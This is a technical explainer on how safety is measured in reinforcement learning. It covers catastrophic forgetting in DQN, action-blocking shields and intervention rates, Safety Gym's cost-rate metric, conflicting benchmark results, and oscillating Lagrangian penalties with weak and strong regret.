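*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first posted in 2016) had already described agents that periodically return to catastrophes. The agents used DQN, which trains on a stored buffer of past steps. If the buffer holds the last million steps and the agent last hit a pedestrian 1.1 million steps ago, the training data no longer contains a collision, and nothing stops the network's estimates from drifting until collisions look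 attractive again. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the penalty leaves the buffer together with the collision. The tables in the cliff-walking example don't have this problem, since each entry changes only when the agent takes that action in that situation.

In a very simple game built to demonstrate the effect, a player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, and moves left or right by about one hundredth of the hill's width per turn. The reward grows with height, but a player who goes too far right falls off, so the best strategy is to turn back above a certain height. DQN quickly learned to avoid the fall, but after more training it moved right from every position. On Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, DQN settled into a constant rate of catastrophes.

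Lipton and colleagues added a second network that predicts how likely a catastrophe is within the next few steps. It trains on a separate store of dangerous states that it never discards, and its prediction lowers the value that DQN assigns to those states. With this network, every agent on the hill stopped falling within 14 runs. But showing DQN its past catastrophes more often did not help, so a lack of examples can't fully explain the falls. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent needs a warning some distance before the catastrophe. On the Atari game Seaquest, their method raised the score considerably but left the catastrophe rate about the same.

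### What forgetting means for deployment

The zero in the bottom row of the Pong table applies to one frozen policy. After the agent mastered Pong, the probability its network assigned to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. The safety of a frozen policy therefore depends on when the designer froze it, and the learning curve of return might look the same at safe and unsafe moments.

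A perfect test result for a frozen policy no longer applies once learning is switched back on. At the Pong agent's rate of 0.012 attempted catastrophes per episode, a deployed system running 1,000 episodes a day would make about 12 attempts a day. The designer can keep the policy frozen or test every new version before it goes into use. Saunders and colleagues chose to leave the shield in place permanently to catch the agent's relapses.

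### Sixteen million frames of Road Runner

A permanent shield can stop working. In Road Runner, an early version of the classifier kept the death rate very low at first, apart from a few short spikes. After 16 million frames, the rate rose nearly to that of the agent without oversight.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 frames of human decisions they had used to train the classifier, and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. The earlier average combined a long period with few or no deaths and a period with many, so it didn't reflect the death rate in either period.

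If the experiment had stopped at 15 million frames, the early classifier would have been judged a success. A training curve gives evidence only about the behaviour the agent has shown so far, and this agent changed its behaviour after 800 times as many frames as the person had labelled. The spikes were a warning, and smoothing the curve could easily have hidden them. Even the corrected classifier let through about 1,600 deaths per 16 million frames, 50 times fewer than with no oversight.

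Atari agents can still complete violations under a shield. In *GUARDIAN*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how long trained agents played Seaquest before their first violation. The median was 9,634 steps with their own shield, which replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one, and 4,156 steps with a classifier shield. If the risk per step were constant, these medians would correspond to an average of one violation every 13,900 and 6,000 steps. But the time to the first violation can't show whether the risk is constant, and in Road Runner, for example, it wasn't.

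### Attempts, blocks and completed harm

An *attempt* is an unsafe action that the policy proposes. A *block* is an action that the shield stops, whether or not it was dangerous. *Completed harm* occurs when the shield misses an attempt. If the policy makes an attempt on a share $a$ of steps, and the shield misses a share $m$ of attempts and wrongly stops a share $f$ of safe actions, then per step

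$$\text{completed} = a\,m, \qquad \text{blocks} = a(1-m) + (1-a)f .$$

Completed harm is zero if either $a$ or $m$ is zero, so a perfect record with the shield on doesn't show which one is zero. In an extreme example, Saunders and colleagues took an agent that had been rewarded for entering the catastrophe zone in Pong and placed it under the classifier, which had learned from a different agent's games. The classifier blocked every catastrophe, so the agent was as safe as any other when measured by completed harm.

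How often a policy attempts a catastrophe matters when the shield is imperfect. If the shield misses one attempt in 1,000, a policy that makes an attempt every 10 steps will cause harm about once in 10,000 steps, and a policy that makes one every 100,000 steps will cause harm about once in 100 million. A short test would probably record no completed catastrophes for either policy.

When attempted catastrophes are rare, the number of blocked actions is a poor estimate of the number of attempts. If a policy attempts a catastrophe once in 100,000 steps and the shield wrongly blocks 1% of safe actions, only about one block in 1,000 is a real attempt. Somebody has to check a sample of the blocks by hand to estimate how many were real attempts.

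Attempts are also the examples from which a classifier learns. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe. Collecting the 120 attempts in the training set therefore took

$$0.8 \text{ s} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}.$$

Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would not scale to games in which the agent reaches the dangers late or rarely.

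### Intervention rates

An automatic shield's *intervention rate* is the share of steps on which it changes the agent's action. Operators of physical robots keep a similar count of the times a person intervenes. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reports this rate alongside violations for a simulated quadrotor that has to hover despite disturbances. The shield calculates every state the quadrotor could reach in the next step and rejects an action unless a safe continuation exists from all of them.

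The table shows some of the results over 30 deployment episodes. The learning algorithm is PPO, and one version sets the controls freely while the other picks from a fixed list of settings. The shield here replaces any action it rejects with a random safe one.

| Agent | Safety violations | Intervention rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free controls, no shield | 0.94 | none | −0.86 |
| Free controls, shield, learns from the substituted action | 0 | 0.86 | −0.43 |
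| Free controls, shield, learns from its own proposal | 0 | 0.23 | −0.39 |
| Free controls, shield, penalty for each intervention | 0 | 0.10 | −0.28 |
| Fixed list, no shield | 0 | none | −0.11 |
| Fixed list, shield, penalty for each intervention | 0 | 0.00 | −0.11 |

Five of the six agents have no violations, but the violation column doesn't show how much each agent relied on a shield. The shield overruled 86% of the actions that one of the five chose for the aircraft, while another avoided violations in these episodes without a shield.

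Penalising interventions, as the human overseers did in the Atari games, reduced the rate from 0.23 to 0.10. The choice of training data mattered more. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training value estimates on the action the system executed, since otherwise the agent credits its own proposal with the results of a different action. In the quadrotor test, however, the PPO agent that learned from executed actions relied on the shield most. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that PPO does poorly because it is designed to train only on actions from its own policy, and the shield's substitutes come from elsewhere.

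A shield with a safety proof has to reject any action it can't verify, including some harmless ones, so an intervention rate of 0.86 doesn't mean that 86% of the actions would have caused a crash. Interventions can also cause more interventions, because a shield that moves each action to the nearest safe one tends to leave the aircraft at the edge of the safe region, where few safe actions remain for the next step. For shields that hide unsafe actions from the agent in advance, the study uses "intervention rate" to mean the size of the remaining set of safe actions instead of a share of steps.

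An agent can perform well even when its shield intervenes often. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, trained a simulated vehicle to reach a goal among ten obstacles, then changed its physical properties. When they made it lighter or made it accelerate harder, the shield intervened more often, but the vehicle reached its goal about as often as before or more often.

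Their experiment also shows how completed harm can return even if the policy and the shield stay the same. The shield calculates the vehicle's braking distance from its mass and braking force, and keeps the vehicle further than that from each obstacle. If the brakes wear to half their original force, the true braking distance doubles, but the shield still uses the old figure. Collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weaker or the vehicle heavier than the values the shield used. They disappeared when the researchers corrected those values, and with weak brakes the corrected shield intervened more often.

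### The same policy with the shield on and off

The most direct way to find out how much a policy depends on its shield is to remove the shield in a simulator. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) did this in *CBF-RL* with a simulated robot that has to cross a room full of obstacles. Their shield limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle, in proportion to the remaining distance. If the limit is 1 metre per second when the obstacle is half a metre away, it is 0.5 metres per second at a quarter of a metre. The shield changes the proposed velocity only as much as this rule requires.

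They trained policies with the shield, with a penalty for breaking the rule or needing a correction, with both, and with neither. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test rooms in which the robot reached its goal.

| Training | Shield on in the test | Shield off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Shield and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Shield only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
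| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

With the shield on, the policies in the top two rows have nearly the same success rate, and both avoided safety violations during training. With the shield off, the policy trained with only the shield succeeded less often than one with no safety training. It had never collided with an obstacle during training and had received no penalty for steering towards one, so its training did little to teach it to avoid them. These success rates don't give the exact number of collisions.

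Most of the safety that remained after the shield was removed came from the penalty. The gap between 92.7% and 91.9% could be due to chance in a sample of 1,000 rooms. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the gap widened to 91.7% against 87.6%, so training with the shield as well made the policy more robust. The shield also prevented harm during training, which the penalty alone did not.

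Yang and colleagues then ran policies trained with both on a humanoid robot without a shield, partly because noisy sensors make a shield hard to operate on real hardware. In the simulated rooms, removing the shield raised failures from 10 to 73 per 1,000. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead keeps the same shield in training and deployment, so that the policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. Results measured with the shield then apply to the deployed system, as long as the shield's assumptions still hold.

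*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* suggests that the designer remove the shield gradually as the policy becomes safer. The designer can't use completed harm to decide when to do so, since completed harm may be zero from the first day. The attempt rate is a better guide, but only for a policy that has stopped learning. The Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 83 episodes long after it had mastered the game.

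## Safety Gym: final return, final cost and cost rate over training

We can't tell which method is safer by comparing attempted catastrophes in Pong with interventions on a quadrotor, because both the tasks and the quantities differ. Research on safe exploration had the same problem before 2019. Some researchers compared plots of cost over training by eye and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes. Others, including Saunders and colleagues, counted how often an agent entered a bad state. Ray and colleagues designed Safety Gym so that everyone could use the same tasks and the same three measures.

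### Eighteen tasks and three numbers

In each task, a simulated robot has one of three jobs: reaching a series of goals, pressing a series of buttons or pushing a box to a series of goals. The robot is Point, which slides and turns on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; or Doggo, which walks on four legs. Depending on the task, the robot has to keep out of hazard zones or avoid vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each pairing of robot and job comes in two levels of danger, which makes 18 tasks. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe path.

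The cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe contact, whatever the source. A robot that hits a vase and a gremlin in the same step incurs the same cost as one that crosses the edge of a hazard zone. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25. Point and Car train for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. Ray and colleagues trained every algorithm on every task with three seeds, and tracked three numbers for each run:

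- the average return per episode
- the average cost per episode
- the cost rate since training began

The return and episode cost at the end of training measure the performance and safety of the agent that the designer would deploy, while the cost rate measures the harm done during training.

### The case for a rate

Ray and colleagues called their choice of the cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial." They had also considered the total cost and the sum of all cost above the limit.

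The Safety Gym paper objects to total cost because it makes runs of different lengths hard to compare. An agent with 50,000 unsafe steps in a run of 1 million has a lower total than one with 100,000 in a run of 10 million, although its cost rate is five times as high (0.05 compared with 0.01).

Counting only the cost above the limit leaves out harm that the limit allows. Suppose one Car agent takes 24 unsafe steps in every episode and another takes none. After 10,000 episodes, the first has taken 240,000 unsafe steps, but neither has exceeded the limit, so both score zero. Ray and colleagues argue that equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk, so a measure of harm during training should include all of the cost.

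The rate also has a simple relation to the cost limit. If $T_{\text{ep}}$ is the average episode length and $\rho_c$ the cost rate, the average training episode met the limit when

$$\rho_c \, T_{\text{ep}} \le d .$$

With 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of 25 per episode, the target cost rate is 0.025. This allows 250,000 unsafe steps over 10 million steps of training, and 2.5 million over Doggo's 100 million. Unsafe steps are harmless in a simulator, but this many would be unacceptable for a real robot among people. A run that meets the target has stayed within the designer's limit on average, but whether it was safe in the ordinary sense depends on the limit.

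### How a bad start disappears

Ray and colleagues admit that a much longer run could "average away" harm from early in training. Suppose a Car agent is unsafe on 10% of its first million steps and on 1% of all later steps. Its score then depends on when training stops:

| Steps of training | Unsafe steps so far | Cost rate | Meets 0.025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 0.100 | no |
| 5 million | 140,000 | 0.028 | no |
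| 10 million | 190,000 | 0.019 | yes |
| 100 million | 1,090,000 | 0.011 | yes |

The run passes comfortably at the standard 10 million steps, even though the agent's cost was four times the limit during its first 1,000 episodes, which account for more than half of its unsafe steps. The cost rate falls to 0.025 at 6 million steps. Stopping training at 5 million steps would have prevented 50,000 unsafe steps but resulted in a worse cost rate.

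The measure that Ray and colleagues rejected would have detected this. The agent exceeded the limit by 75 in each of its first 1,000 episodes, for a total excess of 75,000. A second agent that took 19 unsafe steps in every episode would have the same cost rate of 0.019 but no excess.

The other weakness they acknowledge is that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one. An agent that alternates between 50 unsafe steps and none has the same rate as one that always takes 25, although the steady agent is clearly preferable.

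Both problems are much smaller if a paper plots the cost rate over time, as Ray and colleagues did for all 18 tasks. Multiplying the rate at any point by the number of steps so far gives the cumulative count. A single value from the end of training doesn't show how that count grew.

### Rules for ranking agents

Ray and colleagues use two rules to compare agents. First, any agent that breaks the cost limit ranks below every agent that meets it. Second, if two agents meet the limit and have trained for the same amount, one *dominates* the other if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure. If one has the higher return and the other has the lower cost rate, neither dominates.

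The rules rank any agent that exceeds the cost limit below any agent that stays within it, so an agent with a return of 20 and a cost of 26 ranks below one that stands still and earns nothing.

To compare algorithms across tasks, Ray and colleagues divide each score by a reference value for the task, which they took from PPO trained without any constraint. If the superscript $E$ marks PPO's value in task $E$, the normalised return, violation and cost rate are

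$$\bar J_r = \frac{J_r}{J_r^E}, \qquad \bar M_c = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\; J_c^E - d)}, \qquad \bar\rho_c = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^E} .$$

Here $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the average return and cost per episode at the end of training, and $\varepsilon$ (one millionth) prevents division by zero. PPO scores 1 on all three by definition.

The normalised violation depends heavily on how far PPO exceeds the cost limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and an agent has a cost of 50 per episode. If PPO ends at a cost of 75, the agent exceeds the limit by half as much as PPO and scores 0.5. If PPO ends at 225, the agent scores 0.125. The agent has the same cost in both tasks but looks four times better in the second.

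The formula also sets the violation to zero for any cost below the limit, so a run below the limit can't offset one above it. If the limit is 25, three runs with costs of 15, 25 and 35 meet it on average, but their average violation is above zero because the third run exceeds the limit by 10. Even a method that meets the limit on average will therefore tend to show a small positive violation. Ray and colleagues allow for this by asking for a violation of zero "or within noise of zero", but their tables include no error ranges to show how large the noise is.

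The normalised cost rate doesn't show whether a method met the target of 0.025, because the target's normalised value depends on PPO's cost rate. A run exactly on target scores 0.25 if PPO's rate is 0.1, and 0.5 if PPO's rate is 0.05. Readers have to go back to the plots to find out whether a method met the target.

### Three columns, three winners

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian subtract a penalty for cost and adjust its size as training proceeds. CPO, short for Constrained Policy Optimization, calculates a new penalty from scratch at every update. These are the averages over all 18 tasks:

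| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

TRPO has the highest return, TRPO-Lagrangian the smallest violation and PPO-Lagrangian the lowest cost rate. Among the three constrained methods, CPO has the highest return, more than twice that of either Lagrangian method.

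Under the ranking rules, CPO drops out because its violation is far from zero. Neither of the two remaining methods dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate. The higher return matters more if training takes place in a simulator, but the lower cost rate might matter more if the agent trains on a real floor.

This verdict changes on the smaller set of six tasks that Ray and colleagues recommend for researchers with limited computing power. On those six, TRPO-Lagrangian scores 0.565 on return and 0.322 on cost rate, against 0.38 and 0.323 for PPO-Lagrangian. TRPO-Lagrangian now dominates, but its cost rate is lower by only 0.001. Three seeds per task are too few to establish such a small difference, so the two methods are better described as equally safe in training on these tasks.

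The Doggo tasks show how much the rules favour caution. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.0 there, meaning its robots accomplished essentially nothing, and a violation of 0.021. CPO had a return of 0.552 but exceeded the limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did. PPO-Lagrangian ranks higher because its violation was smaller, which is easier to achieve when an agent does almost nothing.

PPO-Lagrangian's violation of 0.026 and its cost rate of 0.245 are not directly comparable, because the violation counts only unsafe steps beyond the permitted 25, while the cost rate counts all of them. An agent that took exactly 25 unsafe steps in every episode would have a violation of zero and a cost rate well above zero. The roughly tenfold difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that training was ten times as dangerous as the final policy.

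Standard algorithms without a memory of past experience cannot bring the cost rate down to zero. Ray and colleagues point out that these algorithms have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them, and see more promise in agents that store their experience or learn a model of their surroundings.

### What later benchmarks kept

Two collections of tasks and algorithms kept Safety Gym's third measure, the cost rate over training. *GUARD* (2023) plots return, cost and cost rate together, each relative to unconstrained TRPO, and sets the target cost to zero. *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Linrui Zhang, Qin Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the share of unsafe steps both in test episodes and over the whole of training, which makes the two easy to compare.

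The table shows some of their results on two tasks. In one, a cart balances a pole without letting it swing too fast. In the other, the four-legged robot Ant runs under a speed limit. Recovery RL hands control to a separate safety policy when an action looks risky. Safety Layer adjusts each proposed action towards one it predicts to be safe. Feasible Actor-Critic is a Lagrangian method whose penalty varies with the situation.

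| Task | Method | Unsafe steps in tests | Unsafe steps over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | Recovery RL | 0.10% | 16.63% |
| Pole | Lagrangian | 0.03% | 9.05% |
| Pole | Feasible Actor-Critic | 0.02% | 2.07% |
| Ant | Safety Layer | 12.73% | 8.00% |
| Ant | Recovery RL | 15.10% | 8.25% |
| Ant | Lagrangian | 27.17% | 8.01% |

On the pole task, all three methods look almost perfectly safe in tests. Over 100,000 training steps, however, Recovery RL took about 16,600 unsafe steps and Feasible Actor-Critic about 2,100. On the Ant task, the training column hardly separates the methods, while their test results range from 13% to 27%. (The 27% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 14 points.)

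The Ant agents were also more dangerous after training than during it, so a low average cost rate over training doesn't guarantee a safe final policy. For an agent that ignored cost, the share of unsafe steps was 63% over training and 95% in the final tests. Early in training, the ant can't yet run fast enough to break the speed limit, so a low cost rate at that stage may reflect incompetence.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym with newer software and more robots and tasks. Tomilin and colleagues describe it as the most widely used benchmark for safe robot control. Its results tables give return and cost from ten evaluation runs, with the usual cost limit of 25, but drop the cost rate. For training, a chart sorts episode costs into bands from "strongly safe" to "strongly unsafe". This shows how costs were spread around the limit, which a cost rate can't,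 but it doesn't show how much harm each method did in total.

Ji and colleagues improved the cost column by dividing each cost by the limit instead of by PPO's result, so a value above 1 always means a violation.

### Disagreement about the final cost

With the cost rate gone, a reader has to rely on the final cost, which turns out to vary a great deal between studies. Ji and colleagues ran their own versions of CPO and the Lagrangian methods next to the code that OpenAI had released for Safety Gym. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, later tested the same methods again. Here are the average costs per episode on PointGoal1, in which the Point robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazard zones:

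| Method | New code, 2023 | OpenAI code, 2023 | Re-test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 27 | 50 | 19 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 38 | 19 | 55 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 24 | 47 |

With OpenAI's code, PPO-Lagrangian meets the cost limit of 25 and CPO's cost is twice the limit, which agrees with the 2019 results. With the new code, CPO is the safer of the two. In the re-test, only CPO meets the limit, but its average return is 2.9, compared with 25.7 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

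The published figures don't show why the results differ. The studies used different code and possibly different settings, and each result comes from only a few training runs. Tetteh and Fleming also turned off exploration in their tests by always taking the policy's mean action. The 2019 finding that Lagrangian methods "more-or-less reliably" enforce the limit should therefore be read as a result about the specific code and settings used.

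Tetteh and Fleming were mainly concerned that an average over test episodes can hide the worst ones, so they added the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes as a measure. They compared the standard methods only on finished policies, but plotted training curves for a second experiment with stronger constraints.

### Training cost in 2025 and 2026

The newer benchmarks follow the same pattern. The main results of CRAX, the 2026 suite by Tomilin and colleagues, give final return, final cost, the share of tasks on which each method is safe, and its number of "wins". A method wins a task if it has the highest return among the methods that meet the limit. Training appears only in an appendix, as a measure called cumulative violation:

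$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat C(t) - d,\; 0\big)\, dt .$$

Here $\hat C(t)$ is the average cost per episode after $t$ steps of training, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. The score is the average excess over the limit, divided by the limit. For the Car agent with the bad start, the excess is 75 for a tenth of training and zero afterwards, so the average is 7.5 and the score is 7.5/25 = 0.3. The agent that always took 19 unsafe steps scores zero.

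Ray and colleagues argued against this kind of measure because it ignores all harm below the limit. CRAX also calculates it from evaluations of the policy at different stages of training instead of from the agent's actual experience, so it may miss harm caused by exploration. Its advantage is that a long safe period can't cancel an earlier violation, although the violation counts for less in a longer run.

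In the main results, the penalty method P3O won 8 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, more than any other method. But in the appendix, Tomilin and colleagues measured training violations for four methods on the easiest level, and P3O exceeded the limit by the most on all but one of the tasks where any method exceeded it. A designer who trains on real hardware would probably choose badly by picking the method with the most wins.

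*SafeOR-Gym* plots the average cost in each training epoch, and its results table covers ten evaluation episodes per method. For agents that learn only from stored data, the usual test doesn't include training. In the protocol used by *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), a policy counts as safe if its average evaluation cost over three training runs, with 20 episodes each, is within the limit. Such an agent takes no actions while it learns, so its training cost is zero by definition, and any harm happened earlier, when somebody collected the data.

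The cost rate now appears mainly in papers that propose a single method. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) lists return, episode cost and cost rate in its results table, as Ray and colleagues proposed. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on automated driving, the cost rate adds information that episode cost lacks. Each episode ends at the first collision or road exit, so its cost is either 0 or 1. A car that always crashes after 10 steps and one that always crashes after 390 both have an episode cost of 1, but their cost rates are 0.1 and about 0.0026.

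Other recent papers measure training in ways that are close to the cost rate:

- *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports the average cost over all training episodes. When every episode has 1,000 steps, this is simply the cost rate multiplied by 1,000. The paper adds the average excess among the episodes that broke the limit, so a reader can tell frequent small violations from rare large ones.
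- *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) gives the return over the last 20 episodes of each task next to the total cost during training. The totals are comparable only between agents that trained for equally long.
- *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) counts how many training episodes reached the goal, and how many did so without a violation. An idle agent scores zero on both counts, which solves the problem of the motionless Doggo. But the counts leave out harm in episodes that never reached the goal, and those may be the most dangerous ones.

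*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a stricter standard than any of these. It requires every policy the agent uses during learning to have an expected cost within the limit, so the Car agent with the bad start would fail immediately. It checks this by running separate evaluation episodes at each stage of training. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot each extra episode would add to the risk being measured.

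### Violations in training and rates in tests

A designer can combine a training count with a test rate. Xiao Zhang, Hai Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, counted violations during training and then ran each finished policy for 500 test episodes. They changed the Safety Gym rules to end an episode at the first violation, so each violation is one failed episode.

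Their method, DEA-RRL, tries to recognise dead ends, which are situations where an accident has become unavoidable. A recovery policy takes over before the robot enters one. They compared it with four others: SAC, which ignores safety, WCSAC, a Lagrangian method that focuses on bad outcomes, Recovery RL, and IQL, which learns only from stored data. These are the results for Doggo on the easier goal task:

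| Method | Average return | Violations in training | Test episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 16.96 | 31,450 | 90.8% |
| WCSAC | 1.06 | 10,825 | 1.3% |
| Recovery RL | 6.97 | 546 | 22.0% |
| DEA-RRL | 7.00 | 706 | 4.8% |
| IQL | 18.89 | 0 | 83.8% |

IQL has the best training record and nearly the worst test record. WCSAC has the lowest test rate, but had 15 times as many violations in training as DEA-RRL.

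If the designer freezes the policy and the test rate $p$ also holds in deployment, the expected number of violations after $K$ episodes of use is

$$N_{\text{train}} + pK .$$

IQL commits 706 fewer violations than DEA-RRL during training but 0.79 more per episode afterwards, so its total overtakes DEA-RRL's after about 900 episodes. Recovery RL starts with 160 fewer violations than DEA-RRL, and its advantage lasts about as long. WCSAC has a lower test rate than DEA-RRL but needs around 289,000 episodes to make up for its additional training violations. DEA-RRL is therefore the better choice for a robot that trains in the real world and then works for a few thousand episodes. Training in simulation would prevent WCSAC's training violations from causing real accidents, but WCSAC would still be a poor choice because its return was only about a seventh of DEA-RRL's.

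The calculation depends on the accuracy of both numbers. A test rate of 1.3% in 500 episodes is six or seven failures, so a few more or fewer would move the break-even point by tens of thousands of episodes. The training column gives a count without the number of episodes, so readers can't convert it to a rate and check how much each agent improved.

The count of 706 covers only the period in which the agent controlled the robot. Before that, DEA-RRL learned from a dataset of 2 million steps, half from training an SAC agent and half from random actions. The researchers wanted this data to include a wide range of accidents, and kept only the 100 steps leading up to each one. Collecting the same data on a physical robot would have required letting those accidents happen.

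## Constraint penalties that oscillate: violations that cancel in an average

Lagrangian methods are prone to the wide swings in cost that a cost rate can't reveal, because of how they adjust their penalty.

### How the penalty produces a cycle

A Lagrangian method trains the agent to maximise its return minus $\lambda$ times its cost, where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. After each policy update $k$, the method measures the average cost per episode, $J_k$, and adjusts the penalty:

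$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_k - d)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the cost limit and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes $\lambda$ as a learned price, which rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of 25 and $\eta = 0.02$. Suppose also that a penalty of 1 exactly offsets what the robot gains from risky driving, so its cost stays put when $\lambda = 1$ and otherwise changes by $-50(\lambda - 1)$ at each update. If the robot starts at a cost of 50, this happens:

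| Update | Penalty | Cost per episode | Effect on the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50 | Cost is over the limit, so the penalty grows |
| 2 | 1.5 | 25 | Cost is on the limit, but the high penalty pushes it lower |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | The robot is overcautious, so the penalty shrinks |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 | Cost is still below the limit, so the penalty shrinks again |
| 5 | 0.5 | 25 | Cost is on the limit, but the low penalty lets it rise |
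| 6 | 0.5 | 50 | Cost is over the limit, so the penalty grows |
| 7 | 1.0 | 50 | The cycle starts again |

When the cost reaches its limit, the penalty is still too high or too low, so the robot overshoots. Real agents don't follow such a simple rule, but *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports the same pattern on a Safety Gym task in which the four-legged Doggo robot presses buttons. Cost and penalty both oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. Engineers know this pattern from badly tuned *integral controllers*, which set their output by adding up all past errors. The Lagrangian penalty is also a running total of past errors, so it stays high after the cost has come down, and falls only once the agent has been overcautious for a while.

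Changing the penalty very slowly can also lead to violations. Proofs that Lagrangian methods converge have usually required the penalty to change more slowly than the policy, but Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may then break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

### Weak and strong regret

Theorists call the accumulated shortfall of a learning agent its *regret*. If $J_k$ is now the expected cost of the policy used in episode $k$, the violations over $K$ episodes add up in two ways:

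$$R_{\text{weak}}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (J_k - d), \qquad R_{\text{strong}}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\; J_k - d)$$

*Weak regret* includes negative terms, so an overcautious episode cancels an unsafe one. *Strong regret* adds up only the costs in excess of the limit. The table compares two agents over 100 episodes with a limit of 25. One alternates between policies with costs of 50 and 0, and the other always has a cost of 25.

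| Measure | Alternating 50 and 0 | Steady 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak regret | 0 | 0 |
| Strong regret | 1,250 | 0 |
| Average over any even number of consecutive episodes | 25 | 25 |
| Cumulative count | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Episodes over the limit | 50 | 0 |

The average cost over a window of 100 episodes is exactly 25 for both agents, however long they train. A five-episode window would show the alternating agent's swing, because its average would be either 30 or 20. Real cycles usually last much longer than two episodes, so a short window will show them, but averaging over seeds can still hide them. For example, if two robots follow the six-update cycle above, half a cycle apart, their average cost is 25 at every update.

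The penalty rule itself keeps weak regret small. If each policy runs for one episode and $\lambda$ never has to be cut off at zero, adding up all the adjustments gives

$$\lambda_{K+1} - \lambda_1 = \eta\, R_{\text{weak}}(K) .$$

Weak regret is therefore zero whenever the penalty returns to its starting value, no matter how far the cost swung in between. Low weak regret for a Lagrangian method mainly shows that the penalty has stayed within bounds.

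Strong regret also misses some swings in cost. It uses each policy's expected cost, so it detects swings between policies but not between the episodes of one policy. For example, a policy whose episodes have a cost of 50 in crowded streets and 0 in empty ones, half the time each, has a strong regret of zero.

### From an open question to a proof

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, raised the problem of "error cancellations" in this setting. They analysed four algorithms for an agent that must learn how its environment works while staying within cost limits. Two of them use linear programming to solve the whole planning problem before each episode, and they proved that the strong regret of these two grows no faster than about $\sqrt{K}$. For the other two, which are Lagrangian, they could bound only weak regret. They believed this difference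 came from the optimisation method rather than a gap in their proof, and left open whether a Lagrangian method could do better.

The question matters because linear programming becomes impractical for large problems. Even the smaller of the two programs has a variable for every combination of state, action and time step. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is a million variables to solve for before every episode. A robot with a camera has far too many states to list.

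Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, gave the first positive answer for an efficient *primal-dual* method, which adjusts the policy and the penalty together in small steps. They proved that its strong regret is *sublinear*, so the average violation per episode tends to zero as training continues. Their proof makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent keeps a separate estimate for each combination.
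- Every episode has the same fixed length.
- At least one policy satisfies every constraint with some room to spare.

The agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs in advance, but the settings used in the proof depend on the planned number of episodes and on how far the safe policy's cost is below the limit.

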